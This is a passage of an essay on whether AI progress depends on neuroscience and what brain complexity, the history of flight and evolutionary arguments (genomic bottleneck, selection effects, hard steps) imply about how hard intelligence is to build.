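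Gershman agrees that inspiration is always loose and that nobody expects to transfer every detail, but he thinks this leaves the word "inspiration" with hardly any meaning. If any vague likeness counts, the claim that neuroscience drives AI can't be proven wrong.

Gershman's objection is persuasive about where algorithms come from, but he still recommends using evidence from the brain to choose among methods that perform about equally well, which he calls convergence. Hassabis and colleagues described nearly the same thing in 2017 as support for existing methods, so the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. They disagree about whether neuroscience can also be the source of new methods. In a podcast conversation between Gershman and the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, Brain Inspired's *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman*, one speaker makes a modest case that it can,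 comparing principles from the study of brains to seeds that researchers might plant, only some of which will scale.

Others think that histories like Gershman's understate how much AI has taken from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* describes the two fields as having helped each other equally. Two commentaries on Duarte's analysis, which The Transmitter's *Machine learning* summarises, go further. One argues that citations miss the people who carried ideas between the fields, and the other that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. The first argument is a good one. Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and Hinton and Sutton both took first degrees in psychology. Their training may have affected which problems they chose and how long they persisted with neural networks while the methods were unfashionable, and citations would not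 show this. The argument from parallels is much weaker, as dropout illustrates.

David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, has worked in both neuroscience and AI. He has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding a post at Stanford, and he was among the 27 researchers who signed the 2022 appeal for brain-inspired AI. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with him from October, discusses the "divergent paths" of the two fields and where they might still meet. The magazine's caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while AI researchers may still learn something from neuroscience in the long term. That order would continue the pattern of the last forty years.

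### A brain-inspired model taken apart

Nobody can test how AI would have developed without neuroscience, but researchers can take a program that its makers describe as brain-inspired, remove the brain-like part and see how much worse it performs. They had a good opportunity to do this in 2025.

In June of that year Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It has two connected modules, a slow one for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation, which the researchers compared to regions of the brain that work at different speeds. The model has only 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading language model. After training on roughly a thousand examples, it scored about 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into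 the other and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini, a far larger general-purpose model, scored 34.5 percent.

In August, the ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on puzzles that it keeps private. The model scored 32 percent, which is still impressive for its size. The team then replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. This version scored within about five percentage points of the original, even though the team had not tuned it.

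Most of the performance came from an outer loop in which the model tries to improve its own answer, a feature the makers had emphasised much less. Adding a single round of improvement raised the score by 13 points. The team also found that the model learned rather little that carried over from one puzzle to another. It still scored 31 percent when they trained it only on the example grids from the test puzzles, compared with 41 percent when they included all the training puzzles.

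In October Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which keeps the older model's loop without the biological reasoning behind it. It replaces two four-layer networks with one two-layer network and has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the older model scored 5 percent. A version with 5 million parameters solved 87 percent of a set of very difficult Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55 percent for the older model.

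Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested which changes had helped. Going back to two separate networks lowered the Sudoku score from 87 to 82 percent, while restoring a shortcut used by Wang and colleagues lowered it to 57 percent. The shortcut saved memory by calculating the slope of the error for only the last step of each cycle, and Wang and colleagues had noted that it fitted the view that the cortex assigns credit locally. In this case, an approximation defended partly as brain-like caused most of the gap between the two models.

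One small model tested on a few kinds of puzzle can't settle the general question, and large general-purpose models have since scored far higher on both sets of ARC puzzles. The loop may itself be the brain-like part, as a defender of brain-inspired AI could argue, since the brain is full of feedback. But engineers have for centuries used methods that improve an answer in repeated passes. A biological story about a successful program doesn't explain why it succeeds, so researchers have to remove parts of the program and measure the effect.

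### Mathematics without a brain-like design

Research mathematics is a stronger test of general methods because it was long considered one of the highest uses of human intelligence and because other people can check the results. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

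By July, AI had also helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which says, roughly, that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a simple test at every point, another set of polynomials will undo it. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

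Such models come out of the process Sutton described, though his reservation about human text applies to them. Their developers did not write down how a mathematician thinks, and they took nothing important from what neuroscientists have learned about the brain in the last half-century. A machine therefore doesn't need to copy the brain, or even follow it closely, to do original mathematics.

A weaker kind of dependence on the brain is harder to rule out. These models store what they learn in the strengths of connections between simple units, an idea that was inspired by brains. Any system that learns so much from examples may need something similar, or this may just be a convenient way to fit a very flexible formula to data, one that statisticians would eventually have found. We can't tell which is true from the success of neural networks, because nobody has built an equally capable system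 without them.

The models also depended on the products of human brains, because they learned from centuries of written mathematics. Mathematicians record their work in unusual detail, and a proof is either right or wrong. Nobody has written down in similar detail how to carry a full tray through a crowded room, so the theorems are much weaker evidence that the same methods will be enough for that task.

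## Does the brain's complexity show that intelligence is hard to build?

Trained networks now do original mathematics with little help from modern neuroscience, but many people still expect slow progress on everything else because they think anything as complicated as the brain must be hard to match. The brain is intricate, it runs on 20 watts, and after more than a century of study nobody can explain how it thinks.

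The brain's complexity is better evidence that intelligence is hard to build if the argument rests on what the brain's parts do. Intricacy alone proves little, since things like rubbish dumps are intricate too. Damage to one small region of cortex, the fusiform face area, permanently impairs a person's ability to recognise faces. Nerve tissue also uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should tend to remove parts that do nothing. If a mind needs 50 specialised parts, and engineers have an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance that all 50 will work is about 8 percent.

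### An easy world and a hard world

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are "almost zero evidence" that AI capable of transforming the world will be difficult to build. He imagines a world where a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough, and argues that human brains there would look exactly as they do now.

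Kokotajlo argues from the pressures on a living animal. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, and a baby with one could hardly be born, so selection would favour clever circuits that get the same ability out of less tissue. A childhood ten times longer would expose the young to predators for ten times as long, so selection would also favour instincts over learning. Evolution tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so finding such refinements takes little extra search. An animal with a very capable brain but no instincts might also have no drive to reproduce. Kokotajlo suspects that most of the brain's complexity may serve to point the animal at the right goals, which is close to what Byrnes says about the hypothalamus and brainstem.

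Bayes's rule gives the effect of such an observation on a belief:

odds of a hard world after = odds before × P(intricate brain, if hard) / P(intricate brain, if easy)

Suppose you think intelligence is equally likely to be hard or easy to build. You expect brains to be intricate 99 percent of the time if it is hard and 95 percent of the time if it is easy. The ratio is 1.04, so seeing an intricate brain raises your confidence that intelligence is hard to build from 50 to 51 percent. If you expect intricate brains only half the time when intelligence is easy to build, your confidence rises to 66 percent, and if only a tenth of the time, to 91 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the disagreement is about how often brains would be intricate if intelligence were easy to build, because nearly everyone agrees that they would be intricate if it were hard.

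### When complexity would be evidence

Kokotajlo's easy world suits his argument because the simple design there needs far more brain tissue than an animal can sustain. If a simple design worked with no more neurons than we have, it would use the same energy or less, so selection would favour it if mutations could reach it. Evolution might still have missed it, since it can't reorganise a working brain from scratch, but the brain's complexity is some evidence that no such design exists. It is weaker evidence against a simple design that needs a great deal of computing power.

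A particular part of the brain can also be better evidence than complexity in general. Kokotajlo thinks an argument from some property of the brain has to establish both that AI needs the property and that engineers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. Brain damage doesn't establish the first, because AI may not need a part that the brain can't work without, just as an aeroplane doesn't need the feathers that a bird needs to fly.

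Kokotajlo gave an example of an argument that might pass. It starts from the observation that people learn from far fewer examples than AI does. That proves nothing by itself, but someone could add that an AI running a company or leading an army must learn quickly, because the world would change before a slow learner had enough experience, and its mistakes in the meantime would do serious harm. They could also add that decades of research haven't produced a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, and that making networks larger helps too slowly. Kokotajlo thought this argument had a good form, but he hadn't checked its claims and suspected that some were false.

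The calculation with 50 parts fails for a related reason. It assumes that engineers build every part separately, but training can produce several abilities in one network at once, as it did with the ability to combine familiar ideas. The chances of successfully building each part are therefore not independent, and engineers may never have to work on most of the parts individually.

### Engines and wings

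Both sides of this dispute have long cited the history of flight. In a 1968 passage that AZ Quotes reproduces, the computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes warned that studying animals had usually misled engineers. His example was the early flapping-wing machines.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, drew a different lesson, that AI lacked computing power more than ideas. He thought computers were still 100,000 to a million times too slow to match people at tasks such as seeing. He compared the search for economical programs on slow computers to designing the best possible aeroplane from first principles. The wings must be nearly perfect if the engine is weak, but "with enough power anything will fly," and the builder can then improve a poor design. He also anticipated part of Kokotajlo's argument by explaining that nerve circuits are efficient and clever because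 spare neurons waste energy.

Kokotajlo turned the comparison into an imaginary debate between Shorty, who expects human-level AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't. They have the same argument twice, once about AI and once about flying machines in the late 1800s. In the older version, Shorty says that the important quantities are an engine's power and weight, and that once engines match bird muscle, the remaining details should take only a few years. Longs replies that birds flap and machines don't, that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. The matching objections about AI are that brains don't seem to use backpropagation, that nobody knows how they learn from so little data, and that evolution also took a very long time to produce them.

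To see who was right about flight, Kokotajlo had a research assistant collect the power and weight of historical engines. He had guessed the result before seeing any data. On the graph, engines improve steadily through the nineteenth century, and powered flight arrives at about the time they match bird muscle. Many of the figures for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the figure for muscle comes from one species of bird, but Kokotajlo doubts that better data would change the picture much. He concludes that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, though insight and experiment determined who invented it.

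### What the Wright brothers learned from birds

The inventors saw it differently. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, by Orville and Wilbur Wright, Wilbur divides the problem into wings, power, and balance and steering, and considers the first two already partly solved. In 1893 a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground, but it failed because its operators couldn't balance or steer it. Nearly ten years later, balance and steering were still the obstacle.

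Wilbur found part of the answer by watching birds. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (May 1900), he told the engineer that a flyer mainly needed "skill rather than machinery". He had seen gusts tip buzzards over, and believed that they righted themselves by twisting their wing tips in opposite directions. He planned a glider whose wings the pilot could twist in a similar way. His notes from about September 1900, *Observations on Soaring*, record that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, have more trouble in strong winds than hawks, which hold theirs level. Earlier builders had relied on the V shape for balance, but the brothers gave it up and arched their wings the other way.

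The brothers couldn't learn everything they needed from birds. When their gliders produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, they built their own testing machines and measured nearly 50 wing shapes. They worked out a theory of propellers, which birds don't have, and made almost 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902 to test their controls. Wilbur had already decided that balance was the main problem when he watched the buzzards, so he knew what to look for. This fits Gershman's view that people can find a principle in nature only once they know roughly what they need.

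Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had a much better engine than the Wrights. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome*, it weighed 125 pounds and produced 53 horsepower, or 2.4 pounds per horsepower. Google Arts & Culture describes this as the best ratio of any engine in the world until 1906. The Wrights designed their motor of about 12 horsepower to weigh no more than 200 pounds, or at most about 17 pounds per horsepower. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903, apparently after catching on its catapult, and failed again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

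Kokotajlo never claimed that a good engine was enough, so Langley's failure doesn't refute him, but it suggests that his "details" were most of the work. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Langley had already flown a powered machine 3,300 feet without a pilot in 1896. Engines could therefore lift a machine several years before anyone could control one with a person on board. Powered flight was impossible without light engines, but a lack of knowledge about control probably accounts for much of the delay after they became available.

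Kokotajlo's example shows how easy it is to underestimate the problem of control. He described a simple craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright, to illustrate how enormous power could replace insight. But the low centre of gravity would not keep it upright. The Wrights had written that earlier builders tried this and that it made a machine swing like a pendulum, and Kokotajlo has since admitted the mistake. A weaker version of his broader point still holds. Modern quadcopters fly with plenty of power and very plain aerodynamics, but they need a computer to constantly correct their balance.

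### How much one case can prove

Human flight is a counterexample to the claim that engineers can never match nature until they understand it. Flying machines didn't need a bird's efficiency, though someone in 1895 could have argued persuasively that they did.

The example of flight is much weaker support for a forecast. If someone starts out treating every frequency from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for how often matching nature on one key quantity leads quickly to success, Laplace's rule of succession says that one success raises the chance of success in the next case from one-half to (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. Even that increase assumes a fair choice of case, and people choose flight partly because it succeeded. Nuclear fusion suggests the opposite lesson. It works in stars, and physicists have long known roughly what temperatures and pressures to aim for, but they have spent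 more than seventy years trying to turn it into a power station. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence and would like a survey of other cases in which people tried to build something that already existed in nature.

Zador and colleagues replied in 2022 that planes and birds do different jobs. Zador had made a stronger version of this argument in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), where he argued that what people call general intelligence is a set of human abilities so narrow that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match it. The success of language models at writing and mathematics counts against his argument, though it may still hold for physical skills.

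### A short recipe for a large brain

The brain's complexity is also less daunting if most of it grows from a much shorter set of instructions. The human genome has about three billion positions, each holding one of four chemical letters. Each letter takes two bits to record, so the genome for the whole body takes about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how much brains differ between people, compares this with the contents of a compact disc.

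The human genome is far too small to hold a complete list of the brain's connections. Zador calculates that in a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing the targets of 100 trillion connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or roughly 460 terabytes, not counting the strength of each connection. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome that holds 200 million bits, and a table showing which of its 302 neurons connect to which others needs only about 90,000.

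Human genes must therefore supply rules for growing the connections, and a rule can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire up a grid of any size. The brain's 100 trillion connections did not each need a separate design decision, so counting synapses is the wrong way to judge how hard a mind is to build.

The limit is still high, because 750 megabytes would hold nearly 19 million lines of code at 40 characters a line. The genome's instructions also need a living cell to carry them out, and a computer has no equivalent unless somebody programs one. And the genome describes only the brain's starting point, while an adult brain also contains what it has learned.

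More importantly, a short description can take an enormous amount of searching to find. A 20-digit combination fits on a scrap of paper, but a machine that tried a billion combinations a second could need about 3,200 years to open the lock. Zador gives an example from AI, though he doesn't draw this conclusion from it. The sentence "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", together with the rules of Go, completely describes a superb player, but all the work of finding that network remains. The size of the genome limits how long the instructions for a newborn's brain can be, but not how many animals had to live and die before those instructions existed.

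### The genomic bottleneck

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour depends on innate wiring rather than clever learning. A spider can hunt when it hatches, and a foal walks within hours of birth. Deer mice dig their own species' kind of burrow even when foster mothers of another species raise them. The genome can't store this innate wiring connection by connection, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. He suggests that it forced evolution to find general rules, which are more likely to be useful in new situations.

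In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules could produce a network that works without further training. They gave every unit in a large network a ten-digit binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, used the labels of two units to calculate the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, and then used the small one to generate a new large network. They repeated this cycle 500 times.

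For recognising handwritten digits, a small network with 1,973 parameters generated a large one with 636,010, a 322-fold compression. The large network got 94 percent of digits right with no further training, compared with about 98 percent for a fully trained network. With 1,038-fold compression, it still got 79 percent. On a harder set of colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76 percent, against 89 percent for full training and 10 percent for guessing. A network for the video game *BeamRider* played almost perfectly from the start even after about 3,500-fold compression.

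The other benefits were uneven. The compressed networks started with a better score but learned no faster afterwards. Rules learned from handwritten digits did not help with pictures of clothing, but rules learned from the colour photographs helped with house numbers as much as a full set of trained weights did. In another test, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. With ordinary training it often slid on its back or tumbled on its head, but with the bottleneck it ran normally.

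These results show that some capable networks have short descriptions, but not that evolution could easily find them, because Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent at both levels and wrote what each network had learned into the next generation's "genome", which animals can't do. Even 3,500-fold compression is far from the 600,000-fold gap in people. Stöckl, Lang and Maass used a method closer to evolution. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), they evolved only the probabilities of connection between types of cell, and got spiking networks that could do simple computations and control movement without learning.

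A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), compares, on two simple tasks, networks trained directly with networks produced by a small generator. Both kinds performed equally well, but the generated ones had much simpler patterns of connections. The paper suggests that a network's size and complexity may be partly separate from the difficulty of its task. If that holds for larger systems, a complicated solution is poor evidence of a difficult problem, because the same problem may also have a simple solution.

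### Is intelligence intelligible?

A short recipe might still be a list of unrelated tricks. Researchers have argued for decades about whether it is, and the answer matters a good deal for AI. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, doubted Moravec's case for computing power from the start. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers could reach human level if people programmed them well enough. He once estimated that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", and that the breakthroughs would come before the engineering.

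Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, define the intelligibility of intelligence as the extent to which efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, instead of being a collection of special cases. McCarthy's view is near the simple-principles end of that scale. Psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby are at the other end, and compare the mind to a Swiss army knife with a separate tool for each problem our ancestors faced.

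Some of the evidence that Salamon and colleagues considered was mathematical. With unlimited computing power, a program of fewer than 100 lines could learn to predict any source of data about as well as any other program can. But this doesn't show that a simple method will work on a real computer. The "no free lunch" theorems show that a learner can do better than others only if its guesses suit its environment. A simple general intelligence is therefore possible only if very different problems have something in common.

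The rest of the evidence comes from animals. Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could make an animal more intelligent by adding more of what was already there. If intelligence were a collection of separate tricks, more tissue would not help without new tricks. Complex learning also evolved separately in several groups of animals. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles. Neural networks have since provided much stronger evidence of the same kind, because larger versions of one design, trained on more data, have kept gaining abilities.

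They also worked out what each answer would imply for AI:

| Question | If intelligence is intelligible | If it is not | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings human-level AI? | A conceptual breakthrough | More hardware or many special tricks | A few general ideas and vastly more hardware |
| How much warning will people get? | Little | More, because progress is gradual | Years of visible progress, with surprises about particular abilities |
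| What does neuroscience lead to first? | Brain-inspired AI | Heuristics copied from the brain | Neither has produced the leading systems, and human emulation is far off |
| Will superhuman AI be much better than people at designing AI? | Yes, so growth may be sudden | Less so, and growth is gradual | Still open |
| Can people understand a powerful AI well enough to prove it safe? | Perhaps | No, it will be a black box | Leading systems are largely black boxes |

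The record is mixed because the table treats intelligibility as one quantity. In neural networks, the training procedure is simple, as McCarthy might have hoped, but the trained network is not. The need for hardware also supports Moravec's view over McCarthy's, though McCarthy was right that the methods in use in 1976 would not have been enough.

The split matters most for safety. Salamon and colleagues hoped that if intelligence rested on simple principles, people might design a mind transparent enough to prove safe. Simple principles of learning aren't enough for such a proof, because it would have to cover what the machine has learned.

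## Does evolution's success show that intelligence is within reach?

Some people argue from evolution that building intelligence should be feasible. They reason that natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, so engineers, who can plan and reason, should be able to produce it too. Moravec made this argument in 1976, comparing AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people flew. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence, and if evolution can do that, people probably can before long.

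Nearly everything depends on the second premise. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke it into smaller steps, which gives the following argument:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

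They call this the argument from problem difficulty, to distinguish it from a plan to rerun evolution on computers, which would need enormous computing power. They accept the first step, that evolution produced us, and are willing to grant the last, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the two steps in the middle.

In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, defends the inference that engineers can succeed where evolution has. He treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how difficult a problem is. Engineers have theory and foresight, and they have achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which no animal has. But a bacterium can build a complete copy of itself in under an hour, and no machine can. Shulman and Bostrom therefore argue that confidence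 in engineers needs its own evidence. They add that someone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the argument from evolution, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution can't.

### Why success on Earth proves so little

The other weak point is the claim that intelligence evolved fairly easily. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

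Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, so every evolved civilisation will find that evolution succeeded, whether or not that was likely. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. We could have existed on a planet without sonar, so finding it here is good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Finding intelligence here doesn't give us the same evidence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

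### Two ways to count observers

How much our own existence should change our views depends on a dispute in probability theory. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, or from some relevant group of them, such as members of civilisations. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers like you exist.

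Suppose a million planets have life, and every civilisation that arises has the same population. Half the planets produce a civilisation on the "easy" hypothesis, but only ten planets do on the "hard" one. You start out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with a civilisation | 500,000 | 10 |
| Share of civilisations that find evolution succeeded on their planet | 100% | 100% |
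| Odds under the Self-Sampling Assumption | 1 | 1 |
| Odds under the Self-Indication Assumption | 50,000 | 1 |

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, both hypotheses make your observation certain, so your probability for each stays at 50 percent. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you weight each hypothesis by the number of civilisations it predicts, and the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve falls to about 0.002 percent.

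Even under the Self-Sampling Assumption, finding sonar on Earth is evidence about how common it is on planets with civilisations. If it exists either on all such planets or on one in a hundred, finding it here multiplies the odds of the first possibility against the second by a hundred.

An example from Shulman makes the Self-Indication Assumption attractive. A radio host flips a coin and phones one number picked at random from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Unlike people who never exist, though, people who aren't called can notice that they weren't. The two camps disagree mostly about whether that difference matters.

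The Self-Indication Assumption also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. If the hard hypothesis puts the odds of intelligence evolving at one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the assumption's supporters should favour the easy hypothesis even if all the other evidence made the hard one a trillion trillion times as likely. Supporters who give any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many people like us must also become certain of it. The assumption does leave some room for intelligence to be hard to evolve, because it counts only observers who, like us, see an old planet and no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few civilisations would see this.

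The Self-Sampling Assumption has its own weakness, because someone has to choose which observers to count. If clever animals on every living planet were counted, the share of observers who belong to a civilisation would be larger under the easy hypothesis, and finding yourself in one would favour that hypothesis after all.

In my example, a million planets were enough for somebody to evolve under both hypotheses, but odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would require a universe far larger than the part we can see, which has roughly 10²³ stars. If nothing lay beyond that part, such low odds would almost certainly have left no one anywhere, so our existence would be strong evidence against them on either assumption. Many cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously, so odds that low remain possible.

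### Clever animals on other branches

Any cleverness that evolved on other branches of the family tree counts as evidence whichever assumption you prefer, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence, and everything it requires, evolved at least once among our own ancestors.

Yet clever animals also evolved outside the branch that produced apes and humans. The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses use tools, solve puzzles and unscrew jar lids. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

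Suppose only one branch in a million had the luck needed to get from the worm to a crow's level of intelligence. Our ancestors must have had that luck, but the chance that crows and octopuses both had it too would be one in a trillion. If each had an even chance instead, the chance that both would succeed would be one in four. So if each branch needed its own luck, the existence of crows and octopuses practically rules out an extremely improbable step between the worm and a crow's level of intelligence.

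That condition might fail for crows, because they may have inherited the important circuits from an ancestor they share with us. In that case, evolution succeeded only once. Anatomists have argued about this since the 1960s, when Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge is wired much like the mammalian neocortex, the six-layered outer part of the brain. He concluded that both came from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they evolved separately.

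Three studies published in February 2025 mostly support separate evolution. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues injected chick embryos of different ages with a chemical that labels newly forming neurons, then checked where the labelled cells ended up. Birds and mammals both process sensations through a chain of three types of neuron. The first receives the signal, the second combines it with others, and the third sends the result elsewhere. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, but in the mouse cortex other neurons form before them. The two circuits also grow from different regions, as Puelles had said. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits independently.

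The other two studies complicate this a little. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that one found birds and mammals build similar circuits from different cell types, while the other found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these regions develop. The neurons that quiet other neurons are also very similar in both groups. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have inherited some of the same parts but evolved the circuits separately. Specialists still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth.

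These experiments studied sensory circuits in chickens, mice and geckos, so they are only indirect evidence about how crows came to make tools. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that a crow's intelligence might be like a chess program's, excellent within its limits but impossible to extend to the human level. In that case, its separate evolution would tell us little about how hard human intelligence is to reach.

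### Luck that every branch shares

Octopuses, crows and apes all started with neurons. If the origin of neurons took extraordinary luck, all three benefited from that luck, so comparing them can't reveal it. They may also share less visible advantages. Eyes, for instance, have evolved many times, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems had evolved only once. Biologists are now less sure because of comb jellies, transparent sea animals that have neurons, while sponges have none. If comb jellies were the first group to split off from all other animals, as a good deal of genetic evidence suggests, then either the first animals had neurons and sponges lost them, or neurons evolved twice. Scientific American's *Did Neurons Evolve Twice?* reports that much of the comb jelly's nervous system works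 without synapses, a feature that nobody has confirmed in any other animal. That fits a separate origin, although the biologist Max Telford finds it entirely plausible that sponges lost neurons they didn't need.

Researchers disagree about the order of the branches. A paper in November 2025 put sponges first, but by January its two authors had said they would retract it, after critics found technical errors. According to Scientific American's *What were the first animals?*, those critics say the corrected data strongly favour putting comb jellies first. ScienceAlert describes a 2026 study of a comb jelly organ that works somewhat like a brain and has about 900 cells of 17 types. The study's senior author, Pawel Burkhardt, thinks centralised nervous systems evolved more than once.

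If neurons did evolve twice, they were probably not a freak accident. But comb jellies never became clever, so our ancestors may still have been lucky to get a nervous system that worked well when it grew larger.

It is also unclear how hard the step from apes to people was. No other living species has reached our level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to build a civilisation takes over the planet. People may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction, for example. Most civilisations would therefore be alone on their planets even if the last step were easy.

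### Five locks in one hour

The timing of evolution also suggests how hard intelligence is to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took a large part of the time available on Earth. The planet is about 4.5 billion years old, and on later estimates the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion. The time intelligence typically takes to evolve has no obvious connection to how long a planet stays habitable, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

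He suggested that evolution had to pass through a few "hard steps", each of them unlikely to happen within a planet's habitable life. Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with an example about locks. Somebody has to open five locks by trial and error within an hour. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about the people who succeed. In Hanson's example of a success, the three longest times are 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. You can't tell from these times which lock was the hardest, and a lock that took a million years on average would look much the same. So we can learn almost nothing about how hard evolution's hard steps were from when they happened.

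They do tell us something about how many there were. If every step is very unlikely, the chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* grows roughly as *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed within 5.6 billion years, the share that have done so after 4.5 billion is therefore about

(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ

With seven hard steps, the chance of arriving as early as we did is 22 percent, so our early arrival would be unremarkable. With 20 steps the chance is just over 1 percent, and with a hundred it is about three in ten billion. Evolution can't have depended on hundreds of hard steps, at least if they happened one after another as the model assumes. Shulman estimates that there were between zero and seven.

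The model also allows for one hard step since our line split from the chimpanzees' about 6 million years ago, but it makes a second unlikely. Observers would appear soon after the last hard step, so that step could well be recent. If there were five hard steps and the last one produced us, the other four should be scattered over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million years is about 4 × 6/4,500, or half a percent.

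### Waiting for oxygen

Carter at first proposed only one or two hard steps, but raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and humans. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether any of these steps was hard.

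Their main evidence is that Earth changed. People need at least 53 percent of today's oxygen level, and the air has reliably had that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9 percent of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less of it. On this account, we arrived late because the atmosphere was unsuitable for most of Earth's history, and evolution moved fairly quickly once it became suitable. Carter had dismissed quick evolution because he couldn't think of anything that would have delayed it.

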